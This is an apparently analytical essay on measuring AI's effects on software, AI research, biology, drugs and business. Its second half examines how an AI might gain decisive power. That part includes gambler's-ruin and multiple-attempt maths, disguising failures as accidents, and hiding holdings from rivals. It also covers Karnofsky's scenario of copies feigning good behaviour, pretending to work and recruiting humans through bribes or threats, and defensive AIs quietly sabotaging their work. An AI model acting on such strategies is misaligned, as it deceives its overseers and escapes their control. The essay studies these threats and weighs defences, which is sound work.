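*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company for 28 months, whereas the GitHub study compares many developers who adopted AI at different times. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave the engineers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. They reached 2.09 times the original level in the tenth month.

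Each developer's output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used the tools more, and had doubled after roughly nine months. This is good evidence that part of the delay between a model becoming capable and having a large effect comes from people learning how to use it. But the models also improved over those months, so a developer with nine months' experience in 2026 had a better tool than a beginner in 2025. He and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the different model generations.

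The extra pull requests were larger than before, and more of them added features or fixed bugs, so the developers didn't reach the target merely by splitting their work into smaller pieces. At most a fifth of the increase came from working more days. The gains were larger in newer parts of the company's software and almost absent in old ones. The company placed no limit on how much its engineers could spend on AI, which makes it an unusually favourable case, and He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound rather than an average.

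Reviewing became the new bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat. Human reviews may have contributed little, or problems may take longer than a few months to appear.

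Something similar may be happening in open-source software for AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined tens of thousands of merged pull requests per quarter and found that human reviewers were making fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not AI had written it. AI-written changes were also less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

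Earlier measurements of AI's effect on programming were much less favourable. He and colleagues cite a field study in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI. Better models, more practice and different kinds of work probably all contribute to the contrast. Treating the slowdown as a lasting limit on AI's usefulness would have proved wrong within about a year, at least for companies like this one.

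The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide to AI's effect. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this had raised developers' output by only 3.6%. If all the AI-written code had been additional, output would have risen by about 41% (0.29/0.71). Most of the AI-written code apparently replaced code that people would otherwise have written. Developers may have saved time, but this measure doesn't show what they did with that time.

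### AI research

The same problem affects the best-known figure about AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* adds that a typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also reported finding no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI.

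All of these figures are Anthropic's own. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a better measure in November 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combines models' scores on many tests into one index and compares how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

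According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, though it also considers 1.3 or 3 times plausible. It is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it.

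If the guess is right, AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 2 times the old rate, and Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times that rate without it. AI therefore makes its research about 2/1.2 = 1.7 times as fast, which is a large effect but slightly less than the doubling that Anthropic said it had not found. If the total speed-up were 3 instead of 2, AI would be making research about 2.1 times as fast. METR's numbers are too uncertain to determine whether AI has doubled the pace of research.

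Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had earlier criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

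The staff could still be right about their own tasks. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work in a research project by a factor of 12 but doesn't speed up the other 45%, which might consist of waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next. The project takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 = 0.50 of the original time, so it finishes only twice as fast.

METR's estimate is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. The result also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects very rapid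 progress, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for one jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what caused the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help others go faster too. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

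Anthropic and its critics also disagree about what the speed-up means for its safety rules. In its *System Card* (2026) for the models released in September, Anthropic judged that their effect on its research was in line with existing trends and that they remained well below its human researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic again decided in November that a new model had not crossed the relevant threshold, although it was close in ability to the one behind METR's estimate.

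Whether the speed-up continues matters more than how large it is now. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the following year, but it isn't confident in this. Its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

### The biology laboratory

Measuring AI's effect on physical work takes longer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of synthetic biology tasks, using techniques that can serve both medicine and weapons. Of the participants who could use language models, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those who could not.

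The models already outperformed experts on written tests about laboratory work, so this looks like an example of capability that did not produce results. One reason may be that novices lack skills that are hard to learn from text, such as noticing when cells look unhealthy. They may also not know what to ask the model, or may follow its advice badly.

But the trial was too small to rule out a large benefit. With groups of equal size, 5.2% and 6.6% are about four people and five people. If AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, four times as many as this one had. Because so few people finished in either group, the completion rates are weak evidence of whether AI helped people get further through the task.

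The trial also used models from mid-2025. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that its newest model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. That doesn't contradict the trial, because it concerns a newer model. Only another trial with newer models could show whether better advice is enough to overcome a novice's lack of skill.

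Anthropic has tested its models with more experienced people, though the tests involved plans rather than laboratory work. Mowshowitz describes a test in which teams had 16 hours to use Mythos 5.2, the company's November 2026 model, on problems including one about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, or about 7.5 times as long as the teams had, assuming eight-hour days. The estimate for an earlier model was 8.4 days. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also tended to overestimate how new its ideas were and to cite research that was only superficially relevant.

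The model greatly speeds up the reading and calculation that come before an experiment, but the resulting plans may be poor. If researchers have to test more bad ideas as a result, they could lose some of the time they saved. Nobody carried out the plans, so the graders' scores don't show whether this would happen.

AI has had some success with physical objects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the new model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Engineers can test a circuit much faster than biologists can test an organism, and they understand its parts far better, so electronics should benefit earlier than biology. Without a count of failures, though, three successes are weak evidence of how often the model's designs work.

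### New drugs

Drug development is slower still. A company has to find a promising molecule, test it in cells and animals, and then test it in people, first for safety and later to see whether it works. AI can help most directly at the start, but a medicine that a 2026 model designs can't have results from large human trials until years later. Clinical results available in 2026 mostly reflect much older systems, so whether they are good or bad, they don't show how well the latest models design drugs.

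The share of candidate molecules that succeed in trials is a better measure of AI's effect on drug development than how quickly AI produces candidates, because the trials still take years. If AI raises that share from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials yields twice as many drugs, even if no trial finishes sooner.

Detecting such an improvement would take a long time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 10% one, researchers would need to follow about 200 AI-designed drugs and 200 others until each succeeded or failed. They would also have to compare drugs for similar diseases, since companies may use AI mainly on problems that suit it. A few early successes would be encouraging but wouldn't show that AI had made drug development more productive overall.

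### Companies and profits

Businesses deal with customers, competitors and employees, and often can't quickly tell which decision caused a result. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of people in business that McKinsey carried out in May and June, eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. But the share who said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit was almost the same as a year before, when IT Brief UK put it at 39%.

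Slow adoption explains at least part of this, because a technology can't have much effect on profits in a department that hardly uses it. ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports that 44% of the organisations using AI were scaling it across the whole enterprise, up from 38%. Agents were much rarer. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and only 3% in manufacturing.

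The pattern across departments fits the idea that AI spreads fastest where people can check its work. But manufacturers may also be waiting for suitable robots, or for proof that the agents are safe around machinery. Because the respondents were reporting on their own organisations, some may not have known how AI had affected profits.

Profit is also an odd measure of what AI can do. If every delivery company uses AI to cut its costs by 5% and competition forces them all to lower their prices by the same amount, customers benefit but profits don't change. A worker who saves an hour a week may do more careful work or go home earlier, and neither might show up in the accounts. Profit is more relevant to power, though, because it depends on being better than one's rivals. A company with access to the same AI as everyone else may become more productive without becoming more powerful.

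Having an AI run a whole shop would be a cleaner test than surveying employees. The AI would set the prices, order the stock and deal with complaints, so its decisions would affect the results directly, without a manager who might ignore them. The test would have to last for months, because a shopkeeper can look successful for weeks by selling stock too cheaply or putting off bills.

Running such a shop in a simulation first would show how much room there is for improvement. If the best known strategy earns $50,000 in a simulated year and the agent earns $5,000, the environment allows much better results. If the agent earns close to $50,000 in the simulation but loses money in a real shop, the cause is probably something the simulation left out, such as dishonest suppliers or customers who talk the agent into giving discounts. A good result in the simulation alone would be weak evidence that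 the agent could run a real shop, since it can learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation.

### Which comparisons would separate the explanations?

In most of the studies, several things changed at once. In the company that He and colleagues followed, the developers gained experience while their models improved and their managers demanded more output. Giving the same model to beginners and experienced users would isolate the effect of practice. Giving an old model and a new one to two equally experienced groups would isolate the effect of the model. If neither practice nor a better model helped, that would be much stronger evidence of a limit in the environment than any of the small effects measured so far.

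The biology trial needs a similar comparison. Researchers could give one group of novices the mid-2025 models, another the latest models, and a third an experienced biologist who could answer questions but not touch the equipment. If the biologist made little difference, the problem would be the novices' manual skill or the available time, and better advice from a more intelligent model would be unlikely to solve it. If the biologist helped a great deal and the latest models did not, there would still be room to improve the models' advice.

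A company could test whether human approval holds back software releases by letting AI review and release some low-risk programs on its own, while people continued to approve comparable ones. If releases rose and the programs worked well, human approval would have been a bottleneck that companies could remove. If failures rose too, the reviewers had been catching real problems. Researchers should also follow users for longer than three months and, besides counting downloads, ask what they would pay to keep the new programs, since people might value better software more even if they spent no more time using it.

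AI research is the hardest area in which to separate AI's effect from other causes, because a company rarely repeats the same project with and without AI. It could still assign AI tools at random to similar small projects and compare how long people took to reach a target set in advance. This would measure the effect on individual projects but miss the benefit of sharing results between them. Repeating METR's assessment at other companies would help measure that benefit, especially if some used AI much less in their research but had similar growth in computing power.

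## When does a limited advantage become decisive?

Most of the real-world effects of AI that researchers have measured so far are modest, but an agent may be able to use a small advantage thousands of times. Whether a limited advantage could give an AI power also depends on how often the AI could use it, what the AI would start with and how everyone else would respond.

### How small edges add up

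If contests are independent, an agent with a 55% chance of winning each one against a rival has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 contests and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. More generally, an agent whose chance of winning each contest is ½ + δ needs roughly 1/δ² contests to be 98% sure of finishing ahead, which is 400 contests for an edge of 5 percentage points and 10,000 for an edge of 1 point. A very small edge is therefore useful only where contests are frequent.

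A larger edge becomes decisive with very little repetition. Gwern compares the world champion Magnus Carlsen, whose chess rating peaked at about 2882, with Komodo, a program rated 3358 in 2016. The standard formula for converting ratings into expected results gives Komodo 94% of the points in each game. If that meant a 94% chance of winning each game, Carlsen would have about a 1 in 17 chance of winning a single game but only about a 1 in 500 chance of winning a five-game match. Some of the points would actually come from draws, which would make it even harder for Carlsen to win the match.

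Small advantages can also multiply within a single project. Gwern suggests that a scientist's output may depend on motivation times intelligence times creativity, so a small improvement in each would produce a large improvement in output. If a project has to pass ten stages, a researcher with a 55% chance at each stage completes 2.6 times as many projects as one with a 50% chance. But a researcher with that advantage at only one stage completes just 10% more. The developers in the GitHub study were closer to the one-stage case, because AI helped them far more with writing code than with deciding what to release.

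### Shared mistakes and single chances

This arithmetic fails if the contests depend on one another. Suppose an agent's whole approach relies on an assumption about its rivals that has a 75% chance of being right. The agent wins 60% of contests if the assumption is right and 40% if it is wrong. Its overall chance of winning a contest is still 55%, but its chance of winning most of 1,001 contests is only about 75%, and more contests won't raise it. The agent can improve its odds only by noticing that it is losing and changing its approach.

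Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share mistakes because they have the same training. Human negotiators have different blind spots, but a trick that fools one copy will probably fool many of the others.

Some contests also happen only once. An officer whose coup has a 55% chance of success can't rely on repeated attempts, because a failed one usually ends in prison. An AI that openly tried to seize power would be in a similar position. It would do better to use its edge in small contests that nobody considers decisive, such as bidding for contracts or finding faults in software.

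### Starting with very little

Even in a long series of small contests, an agent may lose everything before its edge has time to matter. Mathematicians call this problem the *gambler's ruin*. Suppose the world contains N units of some resource, such as money, and an agent starts with i of them. Each contest moves one unit from the loser to the winner, and the agent wins with probability p. The chance that it ends up with all N units, instead of none, is

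(1 − rⁱ)/(1 − rᴺ), where r = (1 − p)/p

For p = 0.55, r is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The table shows the results when N is 100.

| Units at the start | Wins 50% of contests | Wins 55% | Wins 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 18% | 33% |
| 5 | 5% | 63% | 87% |
| 10 | 10% | 87% | 98% |
| 20 | 20% | 98% | 99.97% |

An agent that starts with 1 unit and wins 55% of contests would benefit far more from starting with 10 units than from raising its win rate to 60%. It can also reduce its risk by staking less on each contest. If each contest moved only a tenth of a unit, the agent would need at least ten losses to use up its 1 unit, and its chance of never running out would rise from 18% to 87%.

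Playing for small stakes takes time, though. With 10 units and a 55% chance of winning each contest, the game lasts 766 contests on average, which is almost 15 years at one a week or 13 hours at one a minute. An agent that expects its owners to replace it next month may not be able to wait. If it started with 12.5 units and staked everything each time, it would need to win three times in a row, and the chance of that is only 17%.

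The formula also assumes the rivals never unite. Suppose an agent starts with 10 units and wins 55% of contests, but its rivals unite whenever it holds 20 or more, which cuts its chance of winning each contest to 45%. Its chance of getting everything falls from 87% to about one in 240,000. If the rivals unite only when it holds 50 or more, its chance is 39%. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, an agent with a modest edge would have to keep its rivals divided, hide how much it holds, or take the rest before they can react.

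### Chess without a rook

Chess gives an unusually direct measure of how far skill can make up for missing resources. The developers of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero have trained versions that play at *odds*, meaning they start without one or more pieces. The table gives some of their results against strong human players. A classical game lasts hours, while in blitz each player has only a few minutes, plus a second or two per move.

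| Missing piece | Opponent | Type of game | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | Classical | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Rook | 17 strong players, including nine masters | Classical | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Blitz | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| Rook | Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The classical games at rook odds come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which also gives the blitz results against the top 50. The organisers offered prize money to make the players try hard. No player won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by the chess site Lichess. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at classical speed an international master, the rank below grandmaster, would be evenly matched with the engine at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster at knight odds.

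Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, had already lost a match 14 to 2 to the chess engine Leela, which played without one of its knights. Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected an extra rook to help him more than it did. In March 2026 Leela played titled players without its queen, while they each played without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only one of them, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, beat it overall, by 20 to 14.

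Skill can clearly overcome a substantial material disadvantage in chess, but a newly built AI would face a much larger handicap. By the usual count, each side starts with 39 points of material and a rook is worth 5, so the chess engine Leela still has 87% of its material when it plays without a rook. A newly built AI might start with only 1% of the world's resources.

Giving humans more time to think reduces Leela's advantage. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a strong human plays about 600 rating points better against it at rook odds when the game is at classical speed instead of blitz, which is enough to turn an even match into one where the human scores 97%. The gain is this large because Leela played at blitz speed even in the classical games. If people could similarly slow down a contest with an AI and used the time to think, they might greatly reduce its advantage.

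The players who beat Leela also simplified the game. In Jerusalem they exchanged pieces until they reached endings they knew how to win. Benjamin won his first two games by blocking the position with symmetrical rows of pawns, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. This fits the idea that a rich domain favours the more capable side, which gives a less capable player who is ahead in resources good reason to remove options from the game.

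Being good at ordinary chess did not make Leela good at odds chess. In March 2024, still using its ordinary network, it lost 7 to 3 to the grandmaster David Navara when it started without a knight. After its developers trained a special network for odds games, it beat the grandmaster Awonder Liang 9.5 to 4.5. That network could practise as many odds games as it needed, whereas an AI could practise taking over the world only in simulations, which may leave out what matters most.

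### One plan or ten attempts

The 20-step plan described earlier, in which each step is 90% likely to work, succeeds about 12% of the time if the agent can't correct it along the way. Barak and Edelman's argument that nobody can foresee how a long strategy will turn out applies well to such a plan. But an agent that can make ten independent attempts has about a 73% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.878¹⁰), and it doesn't need to know in advance which one will.

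That is true only if the agent can try again after a failure. The table shows how quickly its chances fall if people sometimes notice a failed attempt and prevent all later ones.

| Chance that a failure ends all further attempts | Chance that one of up to ten attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 73% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 100% | 12% |

A defender who catches half of the failures removes most of the benefit of trying again. Defenders can also learn from a failure without catching whoever caused it. If each failure lets them cut the success rate of every step by 5 percentage points, starting with a drop from 90% to 85%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 17%. The agent may learn from its failures too. If it raises the success rate of each step to 95%, a single attempt succeeds 36% of the time.

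So the number of attempts an AI gets depends heavily on how its failures look to other people. A failed phishing email does the sender almost no harm, and the recipient may delete it without telling anyone. A failed attempt to take over a power station would probably lead to an investigation, and other power stations would strengthen their security. An AI that needed many attempts would have to make its early steps look like unrelated accidents or ordinary crimes.

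### Hundreds of millions of ordinary workers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that an AI takeover wouldn't require abilities far beyond the human level. Many accounts of a takeover rely on such abilities, for example inventing weapons that nobody else could imagine. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that AI systems with roughly human abilities cooperate to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether they would succeed.

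His argument starts from the fact that an AI system costs much more to train than to run. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could research how to run more copies on each one.

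The number of copies is uncertain, but the argument would hold even if the estimate were far off. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes, there would still be several million, about as many workers as the US armed forces have. The argument also doesn't depend on how far AI can exceed human performance, because copying adds resources and not capability.

Karnofsky argues that AI systems would avoid being switched off by behaving well until they had a base that nobody could easily shut down. They might use promises, bribes or threats to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property for them. They might also stay on a company's computers and pretend to be doing its work. The company would notice the missing income if hundreds of millions of copies stopped working, but if only 1% stopped, that would still be several million copies, and the small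 drop in output might pass for ordinary inefficiency.

The argument's most doubtful assumption is that so many copies would cooperate in secret. Having the same goals would help them, but each extra participant adds another chance of discovery. If each of a million copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance per month of revealing the plan, it would have only a 37% chance of staying secret for a month. Either the copies would have to be almost perfectly reliable, or only a few of them could know the plan. Their similarity would also help investigators, who could test one copy in private and learn how the others would probably behave.

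### Small forces and large alliances

Small groups have sometimes defeated much larger ones. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI Impacts, describes three such conquests by Spanish and Portuguese expeditions in the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage, defeated a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and lost many of his men when the capital rose against him. He returned and captured the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and kidnapped its emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, but by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from states with far more money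 and people.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly with technology and cunning that are only somewhat better than its opponents'. He doubts that technology alone explains these conquests, because 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would probably not have conquered Mexico. The Spanish and Portuguese also had experience of conquest, which their opponents lacked. He suggests that an AI's intelligence might make up for its lack of such experience.

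Cortés's small, skilled force defeated the Aztecs more by persuading local people to fight on its side than by overpowering a much larger army. At the final battle for the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, who resented Aztec rule. The Spanish were about 1% of the army they led. In the gambler's ruin model, the agent's rivals unite against it once it becomes threatening. In Mexico, many of Cortés's potential rivals joined him, and he betrayed them after the victory.

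Several readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had seized the emperor, that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. These are reasonable points about Mexico, but the Inca empire was in the middle of a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Afonso's conquests owed the least to disease, but they were also the least ambitious, since he took ports and did not try to conquer whole empires. Even if an empire still vastly outnumbers an invader after disease has killed many of its people, it may be unable to organise a defence because its commanders and officials are dead.

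Kokotajlo rejects the charge that he chose only successes, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But small Spanish forces also lost badly. Manco Inca, a puppet ruler installed by the Spanish, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. By then the Incas knew what Spanish soldiers could do and what they wanted. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

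The cases show that an attacker needn't be stronger than everyone else combined at the start. They also suggest that surprise matters as much as skill. The Inca emperor agreed to meet Pizarro because he didn't expect a kidnapping. People have been imagining and debating AI takeovers for decades, which should make them harder to surprise, although this won't help much if the AI does something nobody has considered.

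### Authority that people hand over

An AI may not have to conquer anything if people give it control voluntarily. Karnofsky expects companies to use AI systems widely because it is profitable, until the systems take part in high-level decisions and perhaps operate robots and military drones. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't. The first group wins, and by the end its advisers have somehow become the real rulers, using obedient people to put down rebellions.

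This route requires little superhuman foresight. In the gambler's ruin model, it corresponds to somebody giving the agent 10 or 20 units before the contests begin. It also avoids much of the risk of detection, because an AI doing what its owners asked is not suspicious.

AI could come to run a company or an army without anyone deciding that it should, because each step may look sensible. A company that lets AI approve software changes can release them sooner than a competitor that waits for people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers were already approving more changes without comment. A general may let AI control air defences because a person would react too slowly.

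Authority that depends on other people's consent is weaker than it appears. A board can dismiss a chief executive who commands thousands of employees, and an AI adviser has influence only while somebody listens to it. To turn this influence into power, the AI would have to become too difficult to remove, perhaps because nobody else still knew how to do the work. This dependence could develop without any plan by the AI. Companies could reduce it by keeping people in practice and regularly running important systems without AI, though they would lose some of the savings that led them to adopt it.

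### Why institutions may keep the world hard

The case against a decisive advantage relies heavily on this dependence on consent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world through decades of gradual adoption. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful applications, and adopting those applications. They argue that where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly.

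Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to remain in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. A person can control a machine without being cleverer than it, just as an auditor can check a bank's traders without being a better trader. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* uses a diagram from their essay to explain how they disagree with people who worry about superintelligence. Those people tend to assume that a more capable system will become more powerful, so they ask how to keep it under control. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation determine whether it becomes powerful at all.

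Slow adoption gives people time to find mistakes while the stakes are small. But it limits only the authority that people grant deliberately, not the access an AI gains by stealing a password. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* points out that commercial and military competition may also shorten the delay. Evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed so far. One software company doubled its output within a year, but few organisations are scaling up AI agents in manufacturing.

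*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. That is logically right, since a growing agent in the gambler's ruin model also gains units gradually, and an observer who saw it go from 10 to 15 couldn't tell whether it would eventually take everything. A gradual start is therefore reassuring only if people use the warning to change the odds.

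Other critics of takeover scenarios stress how much physical work a military victory would need. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from design to full production, and planning can't replace the factories and test flights. If an AI relied on money, governments could freeze its accounts. Defenders of the scenarios answer that an AI needs only one of many possible routes to work. If ten routes each had an independent 10% chance of working, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one would work. But if all ten required a factory that the AI couldn't build in secret, they would fail together.

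Institutions can also require permission for important actions. This helps mainly because somebody can refuse. In Luuk's simulations, the delay from waiting for permission was not enough by itself to let the AI's rivals catch up.

### Defenders with AI of their own

The chess players who faced Leela played without computers. If they could have consulted a program of similar strength, their extra rook would almost always have been enough to win. People facing a hostile AI would probably have other AI systems to help them, as well as most of the world's money, factories and soldiers. Narayanan and Kapoor favor making society more resilient over trying to stop AI from spreading, because defenders need access to AI too.

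This matters soonest in computer security. Amit Kapoor and Sheen Zutshi report that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks that no AI had completed before April 2025. It could also complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. An attacker who could never retry a step would need about a 98% success rate per step to finish such an attack half the time. But the simulated company had no active defenders or security tools, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a well-defended one.

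Attackers have an advantage because one overlooked flaw may be enough. Suppose a program has 50 flaws that an attacker could use. If defenders independently have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one, the chance that they fix them all is only 0.5%. That rises to 61% if the chance per flaw is 99%, and to 95% if it is 99.9%. Defenders can improve their odds by making an attacker break through several separate barriers. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting through each of five barriers, and the outcomes are independent, the whole attack has only an 8% chance of working.

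Defenders can also go first. *AI #162* approves of Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to people who defend computer systems before releasing it generally. If an attacker later uses the same model, the defenders' copies have probably already found the flaws it finds most easily. The similarity between copies makes them share mistakes, but here it helps the defenders. Going first works only where somebody installs the repairs, and many hospitals and factories run old equipment that nobody updates.

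Karnofsky thinks that defensive AI would not restore the balance of power if the defenders' systems also had goals that conflict with ours. Those systems might join the attackers, or do their work slightly badly without anyone noticing. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of the AI systems compared with that of people, no matter how many companies and governments owned the systems. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* nevertheless agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people should not hold back their defences, since their adversaries will keep improving.

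People can benefit from a defensive AI without trusting it completely. If it finds a flaw in a program, engineers can check that the flaw exists and that the repair works. They can also have several different models inspect the same program, so a flaw that one model hides will stay hidden only if the others miss it. An AI's advice about whether to start a war is much harder to check, because the government can't test both choices. An AI would therefore have more opportunity to deceive its owners about strategy than about software repair, although its advantage over humans might also be smaller in strategy.
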